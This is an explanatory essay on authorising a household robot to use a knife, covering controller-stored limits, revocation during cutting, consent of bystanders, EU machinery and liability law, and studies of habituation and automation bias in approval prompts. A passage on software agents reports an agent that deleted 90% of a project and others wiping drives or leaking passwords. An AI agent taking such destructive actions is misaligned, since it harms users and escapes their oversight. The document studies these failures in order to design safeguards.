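The software that checks the lease has to be as reliable as the limits it can change. AuthGuard-R's core is about 1,800 lines of Python, and Kodathala and colleagues' approval system is about 5,600. Both are research prototypes and lack the evidence of reliability that a performance level requires. If either could freely rewrite a force limit that a controller enforces at PL d, the limit would be only as reliable as the prototype.

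A manufacturer could reduce the risk by storing a few complete sets of limits in the safety controller, such as one for small knives and one for jar lids, which engineers would test in advance. A lease could select a set and make it stricter, for example by shortening the time, but could never exceed its limits. A software fault might still select the knife limits without permission, so the controller itself should check the signature or require a press on a wired button.

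The controller must also keep a record of used leases that survives a power cut. In five of the approval mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested, restoring an earlier saved state let the same approval take effect twice. On a kitchen robot, that fault could make last night's permission valid again after a restart. Keeping the record in memory that software cannot reset would prevent this.

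### Withdrawing permission during a cut

Revocation means withdrawing a permission, even during the motion it allowed. The excavator software checks every 10 milliseconds of simulated time whether the permission still applies. At that rate, a ten-minute carrot lease would involve 60,000 checks, which a computer can easily do but a person can't.

In the main experiment, the operator closed the dumping site at various moments after the excavator had started to move. A system that checked permission only at the start still dumped up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil there. With continuous checks, no soil landed on the site if the operator closed it before dumping began. If the operator closed it during dumping, at most 0.33 cubic metres landed there, including soil already in the air.

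Heydari Shahna and colleagues compared freezing the machine's commanded position with following a planned stopping motion that slowed the arm smoothly and curled the bucket to keep the soil in. Freezing during dumping spilled slightly less soil, at most 0.24 cubic metres. But when the loaded arm was swinging, freezing overloaded the swing drive, and the arm swung back by about 25 degrees and took up to 6.3 seconds to settle. With the planned stop, the arm settled within 2.1 seconds and had almost no backward swing, but it needed more room because it could travel another 33 degrees before stopping.

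The simulation also left out the time needed to plan the stop, typically 142 milliseconds, by pausing the excavator until planning finished. A real machine would keep moving. Detecting the withdrawal could take up to another 10 milliseconds. In those 152 milliseconds, a knife moving at 80 millimetres per second would travel about 12 millimetres before it began to slow, and one moving at 250 millimetres per second would travel 38 millimetres. A kitchen robot should therefore brake immediately and have its next movement ready in advance.

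Suppose the kitchen door opens while the robot is slicing. If the controller brakes the arm evenly from 80 millimetres per second to a stop in 0.2 seconds, the blade travels another 8 millimetres. Deciding what to do with the knife once the arm has stopped is the difficult part.

If the arm freezes between strokes, the blade may be 10 centimetres above a 90-centimetre worktop. A five-year-old is roughly 1.1 metres tall, so the knife would stay near the child's eyes until somebody dealt with it. Cutting all power could be worse if the robot's fingers need power to grip, because the knife could fall. A knife that falls 90 centimetres reaches the floor in 0.43 seconds, at about 4.2 metres per second. The meat-cutting robot has a related problem, because its safety stop halts the arm but doesn't switch off the electric knife. Parekh and colleagues suggest adding a knife shut-off in future.

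A planned retreat can make the knife safer, but it also moves the blade while somebody may be close, so the first movement should be short. The robot could stop pressing, lay the blade flat on the board with its edge facing away from the room, and keep hold of the handle. Lowering the blade 10 centimetres at 50 millimetres per second takes two seconds. The robot should return the knife to the block only after the adult confirms that the way is clear.

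If a hand is on the board, the robot should lift the blade slightly and hold it still rather than lay it down, because the hand might be underneath. This is why the sample lease gives a different response for each type of stop. The robot still relies on sensors to choose the response, so it could lower the blade onto a hand that they miss. When Parekh and colleagues tested their camera without a knife on the arm, it detected a hand in the workspace in 47 of 50 trials.

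The robot must also be able to retreat after the lease has ended. SafeGate rejects every further action once it has halted a task. This prevents the planner from overriding the stop, but it could leave a robot holding a knife. AuthGuard-R allows a small set of emergency actions without new approval, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking for help. A kitchen robot would need the same exception, with the retreat stored in the safety controller so that the model cannot change it.

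It must also be possible to withdraw permission when the adult's phone fails. If its battery ran out, a lease that could be ended early only by a "stop" message would let the robot continue for the full ten minutes. The sample lease avoids this by requiring regular contact, so a lost connection ends the permission. But weak Wi-Fi would then interrupt dinner, and a household annoyed by the interruptions might look for a way around them. A stop button on the wall would at least let anyone in the kitchen end the job without a phone.

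### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that someone with the right key approved a particular description and that nobody has altered it since, but the description may still omit something the person meant. Chepuri and Srivastava ran into this problem in an early test, in which a robot should have returned to its base only when its battery was low. The signed mission did not include the battery condition, so AuthGuard-R accepted an unwanted return. After they added the condition, it rejected the same action.

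A household could make the same mistake by approving a lease that lists the kitchen door as a stop condition but omits the garden door. The software would enforce the lease exactly as written, so the robot would keep using the knife if a child came in from the garden. A manufacturer can guard against common omissions with a standard lease for each task, but it cannot know the layout of every home.

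The checks also depend on what the robot perceives. If its software confuses two rooms, it can approve an action in the wrong one without breaking any rule. A robot that mistakes a thumb for a carrot can cut the thumb while obeying every limit in the lease, unless a working hand sensor stops it.

A signature also can't make the approval wise, because the signature is equally valid whether the adult looked around the kitchen or tapped the button out of habit.

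## Who may unlock the robot, and who has consented to the risk

A valid signature proves that somebody used the adult's phone to approve cutting the carrots. It doesn't prove that this person had the right to unlock the knife, that they understood what could go wrong, or that the other people in the house had agreed to be near it. A design with a single "Allow knife" button relies on one tap to establish all three.

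A person may have the right to unlock a robot, understand what it will do, or have the consent of the people at risk, without the other two. A ten-year-old may understand the robot better than anyone else in the family and still have no right to unlock it. A grandfather who bought the robot has that right, but he may not realise that it will keep cutting after he leaves the room. Even a well-informed owner cannot accept a risk on behalf of a plumber working under the sink.

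### Testing a tap against the conditions of consent

Medical ethics has the most developed account of when a person's consent is valid. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 held that participants must be able to end an experiment. The Belmont Report, a US commission's 1979 guide to research on human subjects, lists information, comprehension and voluntariness as the elements of consent. Ethicists now usually add the capacity to make the decision.

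An adult who approves a lease sees the tool, the region and the time limit, but not the risk. Nobody can yet say how often a home robot with a knife injures someone, but a manufacturer would have test results. If the hand sensor sometimes missed a hand, as the meat-cutting robot's camera did, the adult would need to know that before deciding whether to leave the room.

Capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, people have capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Tapping the unlock button shows only that a person can communicate a choice, and an adult who is drunk, feverish or half asleep can still tap it.

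Consent is voluntary if nobody has forced or manipulated the person into giving it. A manufacturer could pressure an adult by making refusal tiresome. For example, the robot might repeat its request every minute, or abandon the whole dinner if the adult won't let it use the knife. Someone who can't cut food themselves is easier to pressure. The robot should therefore offer an alternative, such as cooking the carrots whole.

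Withdrawing consent is easy if stopping takes one action and works immediately, but this helps only an adult who knows that something in the kitchen has changed.

### People who never agreed

Even valid consent covers only the risk to the person who gives it. A patient can agree to an operation on their own knee but not on a neighbour's. Parents can decide for their own child, within limits, but not for a friend who has come to play.

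Asking everyone at risk for consent would be impractical, and people don't expect it of each other. An adult chopping carrots doesn't ask the guests in the kitchen for permission, and a driver doesn't ask pedestrians. Most people accept such risks because they are small and familiar, and because rules protect those who never consented. Guests can roughly predict what a friend with a knife will do, but a robot with a knife is less familiar, and they have little basis for predicting it.

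The limits that protect bystanders shouldn't depend on whether someone has approved the unlock. If a blade speed is too dangerous for a child who wanders in, it is still too dangerous after an adult approves it. Approval may increase only the risks that the approver takes personally, such as the risk of standing close enough to steady the chopping board.

The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), similarly distinguishes an "operator", who runs, adjusts, cleans or repairs the machine, from an "exposed person", who is anyone wholly or partly in the danger zone. The manufacturer must protect exposed people whether or not they have agreed to be there.

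Unlocking should require proof of identity, but any bystander should be able to stop the robot without it, because delaying a meal by mistake is much less serious than a mistaken unlock, which could cut off someone's finger.

### Hard cases

If a parent leaves an unlocked phone on the sofa, a five-year-old can tap "Allow" and produce a genuine cryptographic signature. The phone should therefore ask for a fingerprint, face or PIN at the moment of approval, even if it is already unlocked. A voice command is even less secure than a tap on an unlocked phone, because a child can play a recording and software can imitate a parent from a short sample, so voice commands should be able to stop the robot but never unlock it.

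An owner with dementia is a more difficult case. Suppose he lives alone and can make this decision in the morning but not always in the evening. The Mental Capacity Act presumes that an adult has capacity until somebody shows otherwise, and an unwise choice is not enough to show that he lacks it. A manufacturer that locked out everyone diagnosed with dementia would take away decisions that many of them can still make.

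However, he may sensibly approve cutting the carrots and forget five minutes later that a blade is moving in the kitchen. Under the Act, a person who retains the information only briefly can still make a valid decision, so his approval may be valid even if he forgets it before the lease ends. Shorter leases, a spoken reminder while the knife is out, or a control he has to hold would address this without excluding him.

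His family could also exclude him without any finding that he lacks capacity. If his daughter set up the robot, she is probably the app's administrator and can remove his permission with one tap. She may be right to do so, but the robot should at least tell him that she has done it and how he can object.

Visitors can be approvers as well as bystanders. A babysitter may be the only adult in the house and know better than the parents where the child is. The parents could give the babysitter a role that expires at midnight and covers only the small knife. A visitor who is passing through needs a clear sign that the knife is in use, such as a light and a sound, and enough time to leave before the cutting starts.

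A care worker is exposed to the robot because of their job. If a client with arthritis wants the robot to cut vegetables, the client can decide about the risk to themselves, but the worker hasn't freely accepted their own risk if they would lose a shift by refusing. The worker should be able to stop the robot or stay out of the kitchen without penalty, and the employer should assess the risk beforehand. If the employer instead tells the worker to approve the unlocking, the worker may also be blamed for an accident.

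A remote operator has a weak claim to unlock anything. The operator sees only what the robot's cameras show, cannot be cut by a knife the robot is holding, and works for a company that may want the job finished. Operators should be able to stop the robot and to request an unlock from someone in the house, but not to approve their own requests.

### PINs, presence, roles and two approvals

Each of the common ways to check an approver establishes something different:

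| Method | What it establishes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| PIN | Somebody knows the number | A child watches a parent type it |
| Fingerprint or face on a phone | An enrolled person is using the phone | They are at work and can't see the kitchen |
| Button at the worktop | Somebody is in the kitchen | It is the wrong person |
| Named roles | The household chose to trust this person | Nobody removes last year's babysitter |
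| Approval by two people | Two people accepted the same request | One copies the other, or only one is at home |

If a four-digit PIN locks after five wrong guesses, a stranger who guesses at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting in, but a child who has watched a parent type the PIN needs only one attempt. A fingerprint avoids this problem, and a button at the worktop puts the adult where they can look underneath. A manufacturer could require both within 30 seconds of each other. No method in the table tests whether the person understands the risk.

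The European machinery regulation gives a legal reason to prefer an approver who is present. The operator must be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must not start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must warn people early enough for them to leave or prevent the start. An adult who approves from upstairs can't check the kitchen, so the robot would have to detect people reliably or warn them and wait.

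Requiring approval from two people helps much only if they judge separately. Suppose each of two adults wrongly approves 20% of unsafe requests. If their mistakes are independent, both approve 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of unsafe requests. But if one adult sees that the other has said yes and goes along in 80% of those cases, the pair approves 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, which is little better than one adult alone. Requiring two approvals also means that more safe requests are refused. If each adult wrongly refuses 5% of safe requests, independently of the other, the pair refuses almost 10%.

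The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Such a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. One of the two may be the person using the system, according to a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

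A wrong match can have serious consequences for a stranger, which justifies the delay. A home with one adult can't follow the same rule at every meal, and a relative approving from another city can offer a second opinion but can't see the kitchen. Two approvals make more sense for rare changes with lasting effects, such as enabling knife use for the first time or adding a new approver.

### How much control people want

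The main argument for letting users decide is that they live with the robot and its mistakes. Control may also matter for its own sake. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites research linking a greater sense of control to better health and well-being in older adults. It also warns of "robot-mediated paternalism", in which a robot acts for the user's supposed good in pursuit of a goal the user doesn't know about or share.

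The researchers, at the University of Washington, surveyed 21 people. Each participant watched a 90-second video of a wheeled home robot with one arm, then read descriptions of four ways to run it and answered six questions about how much control they would feel they had with each. The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and fitted a statistical model to them:

| Version of the robot | Who directs it | Predicted sense of control |
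|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled by the user | User | 3.4 |
| Autonomous after the user has taught it | User | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | Manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| Remote-controlled by a professional | Third party | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the operator |

Handing the robot to somebody else reduced the sense of control by 2.0 points, compared with only 0.9 for letting the robot act autonomously under the user's own program. When an outside company or operator was in charge, the robot's autonomy made almost no difference.

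Participants then ranked the four versions for eight household tasks. The researchers dropped two of the tasks because people had interpreted them differently. For watering plants and fetching the mail, most people preferred one of the autonomous versions. For feeding the dog and playing a board game with a sick mother, participants most often wanted to control the robot themselves. They overwhelmingly chose user control for preparing a snack for a child with allergies and for fetching prescribed medicine, and ranked full autonomy last for both. They also wanted to be more involved when a robot was helping than when a person was.

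Slicing carrots near a five-year-old is closer to the allergy snack than to the plants, so the results suggest that many people would want a say. But they are weak evidence for any particular kind of unlock. All the participants were 18 to 34, 18 of the 21 were women, nearly all had some college education, and none used the robot in the study. Yang and colleagues recommend further work with physically disabled people, who may have more to gain from autonomy.

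The study also didn't include an autonomous robot that asks for permission. When a user lets such a robot use a knife, the manufacturer's model still controls each stroke, so the user may feel more in control than they are. Some participants ranked the user-controlled version lower because they doubted their own ability to operate it, which is a reasonable objection to giving people more control than they can use.

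### Approval and blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest the controls can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

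A parent who unlocks a robot could be blamed when it fails. If the log shows "knife use approved by Anna, 18:02" and the hand sensor fails at 18:06, Anna's approval is the easiest explanation to find. People who formally oversee AI systems face a similar risk. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that if an AI system causes harm, it will matter how closely the person overseeing it followed the instructions. Companies can train their overseers, but few parents will take a course before letting a robot help with dinner.

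The reply is that control means little without responsibility. If Anna gets to decide when the robot uses a knife but never has to answer for the decision, she has little reason to look around the kitchen first. People seem to accept some of this responsibility. In the Washington study, some participants said that choosing to buy and use the robot made them responsible for it, even if it acted autonomously or somebody else operated it.

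Both arguments are persuasive if responsibility depends on what each party knew and could change. Anna should answer for approving the knife while her child was sitting on the worktop, but not for a blade that left its permitted region or a screen that showed the small knife when the robot had taken the large one. An approval she gave without looking, as she had on a hundred earlier evenings, is harder to judge. She could have looked, but the manufacturer chose how often to ask and could have predicted that she would stop looking, so they probably share the fault. An investigator would need a record of who pressed the button, what the screen displayed and what the sensors detected to settle such a case fairly.

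### The rules in December 2026

Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, the designer first removes hazards through the design itself, then adds guards and other protective measures, and only then relies on information such as warnings. For the carrots, the designer would consider an enclosed slicer before a screen around the board, and a screen before a message on the adult's phone.

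The lock on a knife is a protective measure, but an unlock that relies on the adult to notice a danger works much like a warning. A manufacturer that puts protective measures before warnings can't substitute the adult's approval for a screen it could have fitted.

The European Union's machinery regulation makes the same order a legal duty. It takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), and until then the older Machinery Directive applies. Several of its requirements bear directly on an unlock:

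- The manufacturer sets the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor the operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard.
- Where a control involves a hazard, it must work only through a deliberate action.
- A machine may restrict certain functions to certain categories of operator.
- If a machine has to run with a protective device disabled, hazardous functions must need a control that the operator keeps holding, among other conditions, or the machine must provide another way to keep the work area safe.
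- The design should avoid monitoring that requires long concentration.

The restriction on changing settings would probably allow an adult to choose a set of knife limits that the manufacturer has already assessed, but not to enter a higher force. It also counts against letting a model loosen a limit on its own, since that changes the settings too. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess any safety function that relies on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, a requirement that doesn't apply to a wired button.

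The regulation may not cover home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules. Legislators probably had washing machines and food mixers in mind, but the maker of a Wi-Fi-connected humanoid could argue that its robot is a household appliance too.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Overseers must also be able to override the system and stop it safely. These duties don't apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

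The same reform removed machinery from the direct scope of the Act's high-risk rules, so Article 14 won't bind a robot that counts as machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the reform aims to reorganise the duties rather than eliminate them, but that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because workers can die when a protective AI system fails. The consumer organisation BEUC also objected, warning in IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that future acts of this kind could weaken existing protections.

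Standards for home robots are also changing. The current edition of ISO 13482, on personal care robots, dates from 2014. By mid-2026 its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. A draft of a separate standard for household robots, IEC 63682, appeared in January, listed as BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026).

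In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the South Korean policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that the new ISO 13482 covers hazards and risk assessment but lacks binding criteria and test methods for hazards arising from how people and robots affect each other. Lee also asks who decides what risk is acceptable, since older adults are often the intended users but have little part in writing the standard. Lee argues that children, visitors and clutter are normal conditions in a home, so a robot that is safe only around healthy adults isn't a home robot. An unlock tested only with healthy adults would have the same weakness.

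### Whether approval relieves the maker of liability

In the European Union, a user's approval does not by itself relieve the maker of liability for a defective robot. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new product liability law, covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can't exclude this liability by contract, so ticking a box marked "I accept all risks of knife use" would not defeat the claim.

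The effect of a careless approval depends on who gave it and who was hurt. If the robot was defective, the directive's wording leads to these results:

| Who approved | Who was hurt | Can the approval reduce the maker's liability? |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Visiting niece | No, because the parent is a third party |
| Parent | Parent's own child | No, because a child isn't responsible for a parent |
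| Adult living alone | The same adult | Yes, if giving the approval was a fault |
| Child using a parent's phone | Parent | Possibly, if the parent is responsible for the child and the child was at fault |

A parent's approval doesn't reduce the niece's compensation, but the maker may still recover part of that money from a careless parent if national law allows it.

The hardest question is often whether the robot was defective. A court has to consider reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and whether the robot can acquire new features after sale. A knife lock sold for people with dementia might be defective if it works safely only when the owner remembers that the knife is out. The court must also presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence it is legally required to produce, though the maker can try to rebut that presumption. A maker that controls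 the robot's software can't escape liability by showing that an update introduced the defect after the sale.

If the robot was not defective, the maker owes nothing under the directive. The adult might still be liable under national law, for example if the robot gave a clear warning, stayed within every limit and stopped as fast as its maker had promised, but the adult had deliberately held a child's hand near the blade.

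In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law. Most states reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, and many allow a jury to assign part of the fault to someone else. In some states, a parent's approval could therefore reduce the maker's payment to an injured child, which the European directive does not allow.

It is also foreseeable that owners will approve a robot's requests without reading them if the requests come every evening. If a maker's own records showed owners approving nearly every request within a second, the maker would struggle to persuade a European court that the approval was an adequate safeguard.

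## Why people approve requests they should refuse

Suppose a robot asks Anna to unlock its knife at six every evening, and on the hundredth evening her child is sitting under the kitchen table. She might tap "Allow" before reading the request. She might read it and assume that the robot wouldn't ask if anyone were near the chopping board. Or she might only glance around the kitchen, because she has never found anything wrong.

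People may approve a request without reading it because of habituation, the weakening of a response to a prompt that keeps recurring. They may also trust the robot over the evidence in the room, which is called automation bias. Those who do check the room may do so carelessly because hazards are rare, and people miss more of the things they seldom find. A brightly coloured prompt might get someone to read the request, but it would not make them doubt the robot or check the room more carefully.

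The most useful measure of all these mistakes is the miss rate, the share of unsafe requests that a person approves. The overall approval rate is much less informative because most requests are safe.

### Habituation to security warnings

Some of the best evidence comes from a field experiment with phone apps. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) asked students to install and rank three apps a day on their own phones for three working weeks. The apps were harmless, but a warning before each installation listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card, and checked that they knew the rule.

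The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, and about a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. Among the 55 students whose warning always looked the same, the share of risky apps they refused fell from 87% to 55% in three weeks, although they knew the rule and had other apps to choose from.

The model that the researchers fitted shows how gradual the change was. For the unchanging warning it is roughly

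ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 2.08 − 0.027*n*,

where *p* is the probability of refusing a risky app and *n* is the number of warnings the student has seen. Each warning lowers the odds of refusal by only about 2.7%, but after 71 warnings, the average for the whole experiment, *p* is down to 54%. A rest helped. The odds of refusal were about 2.2 times as high when a warning came after a break of at least a day.

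The students may also have approved more risky apps because they noticed that the forbidden apps did no harm and decided that the rule was overcautious. But the other 47 students, whose warnings kept changing in colour, symbols and animation, had the same uneventful experience and still refused 76% of risky apps at the end. The difference between 55% and 76% is therefore good evidence of habituation, while some of the drop from 87% to 76% could be a deliberate choice.

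The same team also showed people in a brain scanner 260 warnings a day for five days. Eye movements and brain activity indicated that attention declined over the week and recovered only partly overnight. Earlier experiments by Anderson, Vance and colleagues had found a similar decline within a single laboratory session.

People can also become habituated to a warning they have never seen. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, asked 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small notice reported their score, and they had to press "continue". Each person then saw one realistic security warning, either before any of these notices or after 14 of them. The percentages below are calculated from the odds that the researchers report:

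| Security warning | Similarity to the score notice | Clicked through with no earlier notices | Clicked through after 14 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website asks for permission to see the user's location | Very similar | 25% | 46% |
| Website wants to install a browser extension | Similar | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | Different | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program file | Different | 3% | 3% |

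The drop for the spreadsheet could easily be due to chance, and the evidence for the extension is weaker than for the location request. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because people responded to a picture of a yellow duck about as quickly after 14 notices as at the start. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) later reported three more experiments, two of them in the field, in which the effect was weaker for warnings that looked different from ordinary notices or required a different action.

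A household robot sends many harmless messages, such as "Laundry finished". If Anna dismisses them with the same tap that lets the robot use a knife, she gets into the habit of approving knife requests.

How often people ignore warnings appears to depend heavily on design and context. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and a quarter of Chrome's, but past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections.

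### What hospital drug alerts add

Doctors meet the same problem when they order drugs on a computer. The software may warn about an allergy, a high dose or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can usually override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 7,098 interaction alerts in one year at a Saudi hospital and found that doctors overrode 92.2% of them.

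These figures include correct decisions, because doctors should override an alert that is wrong. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 alerts for drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all of them unread would have been right about 93% of the time, but would have missed every real danger they flagged.

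Two studies give enough information for a rough estimate of the miss rate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug interactions in American primary care, and *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers drugs that can harm the kidneys. If doctors override a share *o* of alerts, and a share *i* of those overrides is inappropriate, then

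miss rate ≥ *oi* / (*oi* + 1 − *o*).

The result is a minimum because some of the alerts that doctors accepted may also have been unnecessary.

| | Drug interactions | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 24,849 | 4,120 |
| Overridden (*o*) | 60% | 78% |
| Sampled overrides judged inappropriate (*i*) | 32% | 71% |
| Estimated miss rate | at least 32% | at least 72% |

The override rates differ by 18 percentage points and the estimated miss rates by 40. Both miss-rate estimates depend on small samples of overrides, and the interaction sample came only from the doctors who overrode most often. Still, a robot maker that recorded only how often owners press "Allow" could not tell a household that faces few dangers from one that ignores them.

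It is also unclear how much of this is habituation. In the kidney study, prescribers with more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70% on average. Seeing many alerts may have made the first group careless, or careless prescribers may trigger more alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested whether doctors become desensitised over time or are overloaded by too many uninformative alerts. Acceptance of reminders fell by about 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, but the study found no sign that doctors responded less to newly introduced reminders over time. This suggests that reducing useless repetition matters more than replacing old alerts with new ones.

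Timing may matter too. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record to do something else. Anna has a similar reason to get rid of the prompt if the robot asks to use its knife while she is on the phone.

### Software agents and the "Allow" button

Software agents that edit files and run commands already ask for permission many times a day. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 commercial or open-source agent systems ask users to approve individual actions while the agent is working.

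Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about these permission prompts and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

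Respondents still paid some attention. About 77% said they checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. But these figures are self-reported, and people who approve without thinking may not remember doing it.

For *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits with permission prompts before an experiment. Only three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. A sample of 16 volunteers can't establish how common this is, but their answers show how a tired user can replace a series of separate decisions with a standing permission.

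*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, such as wiping a drive or leaking passwords. Inadequate user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision, with some reports falling into both groups. One user switched off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

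The reports show that inattention isn't always why people approve harmful requests. A prompt asking to run a setup script can look routine even to someone who reads every word, because the dangerous instructions are inside the script, so making that person read more slowly would not help. The reports do not show how often careless approval causes harm, because nobody counted the approvals that ended well.

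### Reducing habituation

The simplest remedy is to ask less often. In an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2014), summarised by Vance and colleagues, showing a message more frequently cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to about a third. But asking less often means that some actions happen without a fresh decision, so the manufacturer has to choose which actions are safe without one.

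One option is to limit each permission to a set boundary. Li and colleagues built a system that lets a user allow, for example, searches within one project folder instead of all searches. The agent can repeat actions within that boundary, but the system asks the user again if the agent tries to leave it. In their 16-person experiment, this removed the need for a prompt in 41.9% of the agent's actions. When the researchers replayed 50 real work sessions, the system caught 278 of 291 attempts to go beyond what the user had allowed, while an unrestricted "Always Allow" caught none.

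The method works only if the boundary accounts for what makes an action dangerous. This is harder to do for a kitchen than for a folder with a precise address, because the kitchen's safety also depends on who is in it.

Approving a whole plan at once reduces prompts further. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment where 48 people preferred confirming a task at intermediate points to confirming it only at the end, when one early error can already have ruined the whole task. This is evidence of people's preferences, but not of how many dangerous plans they catch. In another study they cite, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules the participants wrote in advance blocked fewer of the agent's excesses than approving each action did, and a person had explicitly approved most of the excesses that went through.

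Software can also let the agent finish before asking the person to review the result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back every change until the user accepts it, which reduced interruptions on 112 routine tasks without lowering the success rate. This works for files because the user can discard a bad edit. Anna can't undo a cut that a robot has already made in somebody's hand, so she would have to review the plan before the robot acts.

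Changing a warning's appearance has the clearest measured benefit over several weeks, but the students who saw varied warnings still accepted about a quarter of the forbidden apps. An owner may press the wrong button if the buttons move every evening, so the colours and pictures should change while the controls stay in place.

A stronger method makes the person interact with the important information before the button works. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) tested dialogs that temporarily blocked the risky choice and drew attention to a particular field. After people had become used to the dialogs, the researchers put critical information in that field. People who had to interact with the field were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw an ordinary dialog. This method takes extra effort every time, including the many times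 when nothing is wrong.

Blocking a request can also cause harm. Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of an alert that almost completely prevented doctors from ordering an antibiotic together with warfarin, a blood thinner. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the group without them. The researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had delays in treatment they needed. Delaying the carrots is much less serious, but a person with severe arthritis who lives alone may depend on the robot for a meal.

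### Automation bias

Even an adult who reads every word can approve a dangerous request if they let the machine's judgement replace their own. Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act on a problem because the machine did not report it. Anna makes this error if she doesn't check for the child because the robot didn't mention one. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's advice despite contradictory evidence. Anna makes this error if the robot reports "kitchen clear" and she approves while she can hear giggling under the table.

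In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured how often people miss problems that a computer aid fails to report, and how often they follow its bad advice. Students monitored a set of gauges in a simple flight simulator while doing other tasks. Some also had an aid that reported problems and recommended actions. The gauges were always accurate, and the aid was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, about 65% of responses followed the recommendation.

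Professional training did not remove the effect. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator and gave some of them a false message that an engine was on fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. If Anna formed a similar false memory, she might sincerely tell an investigator that she had checked the kitchen when she had not.

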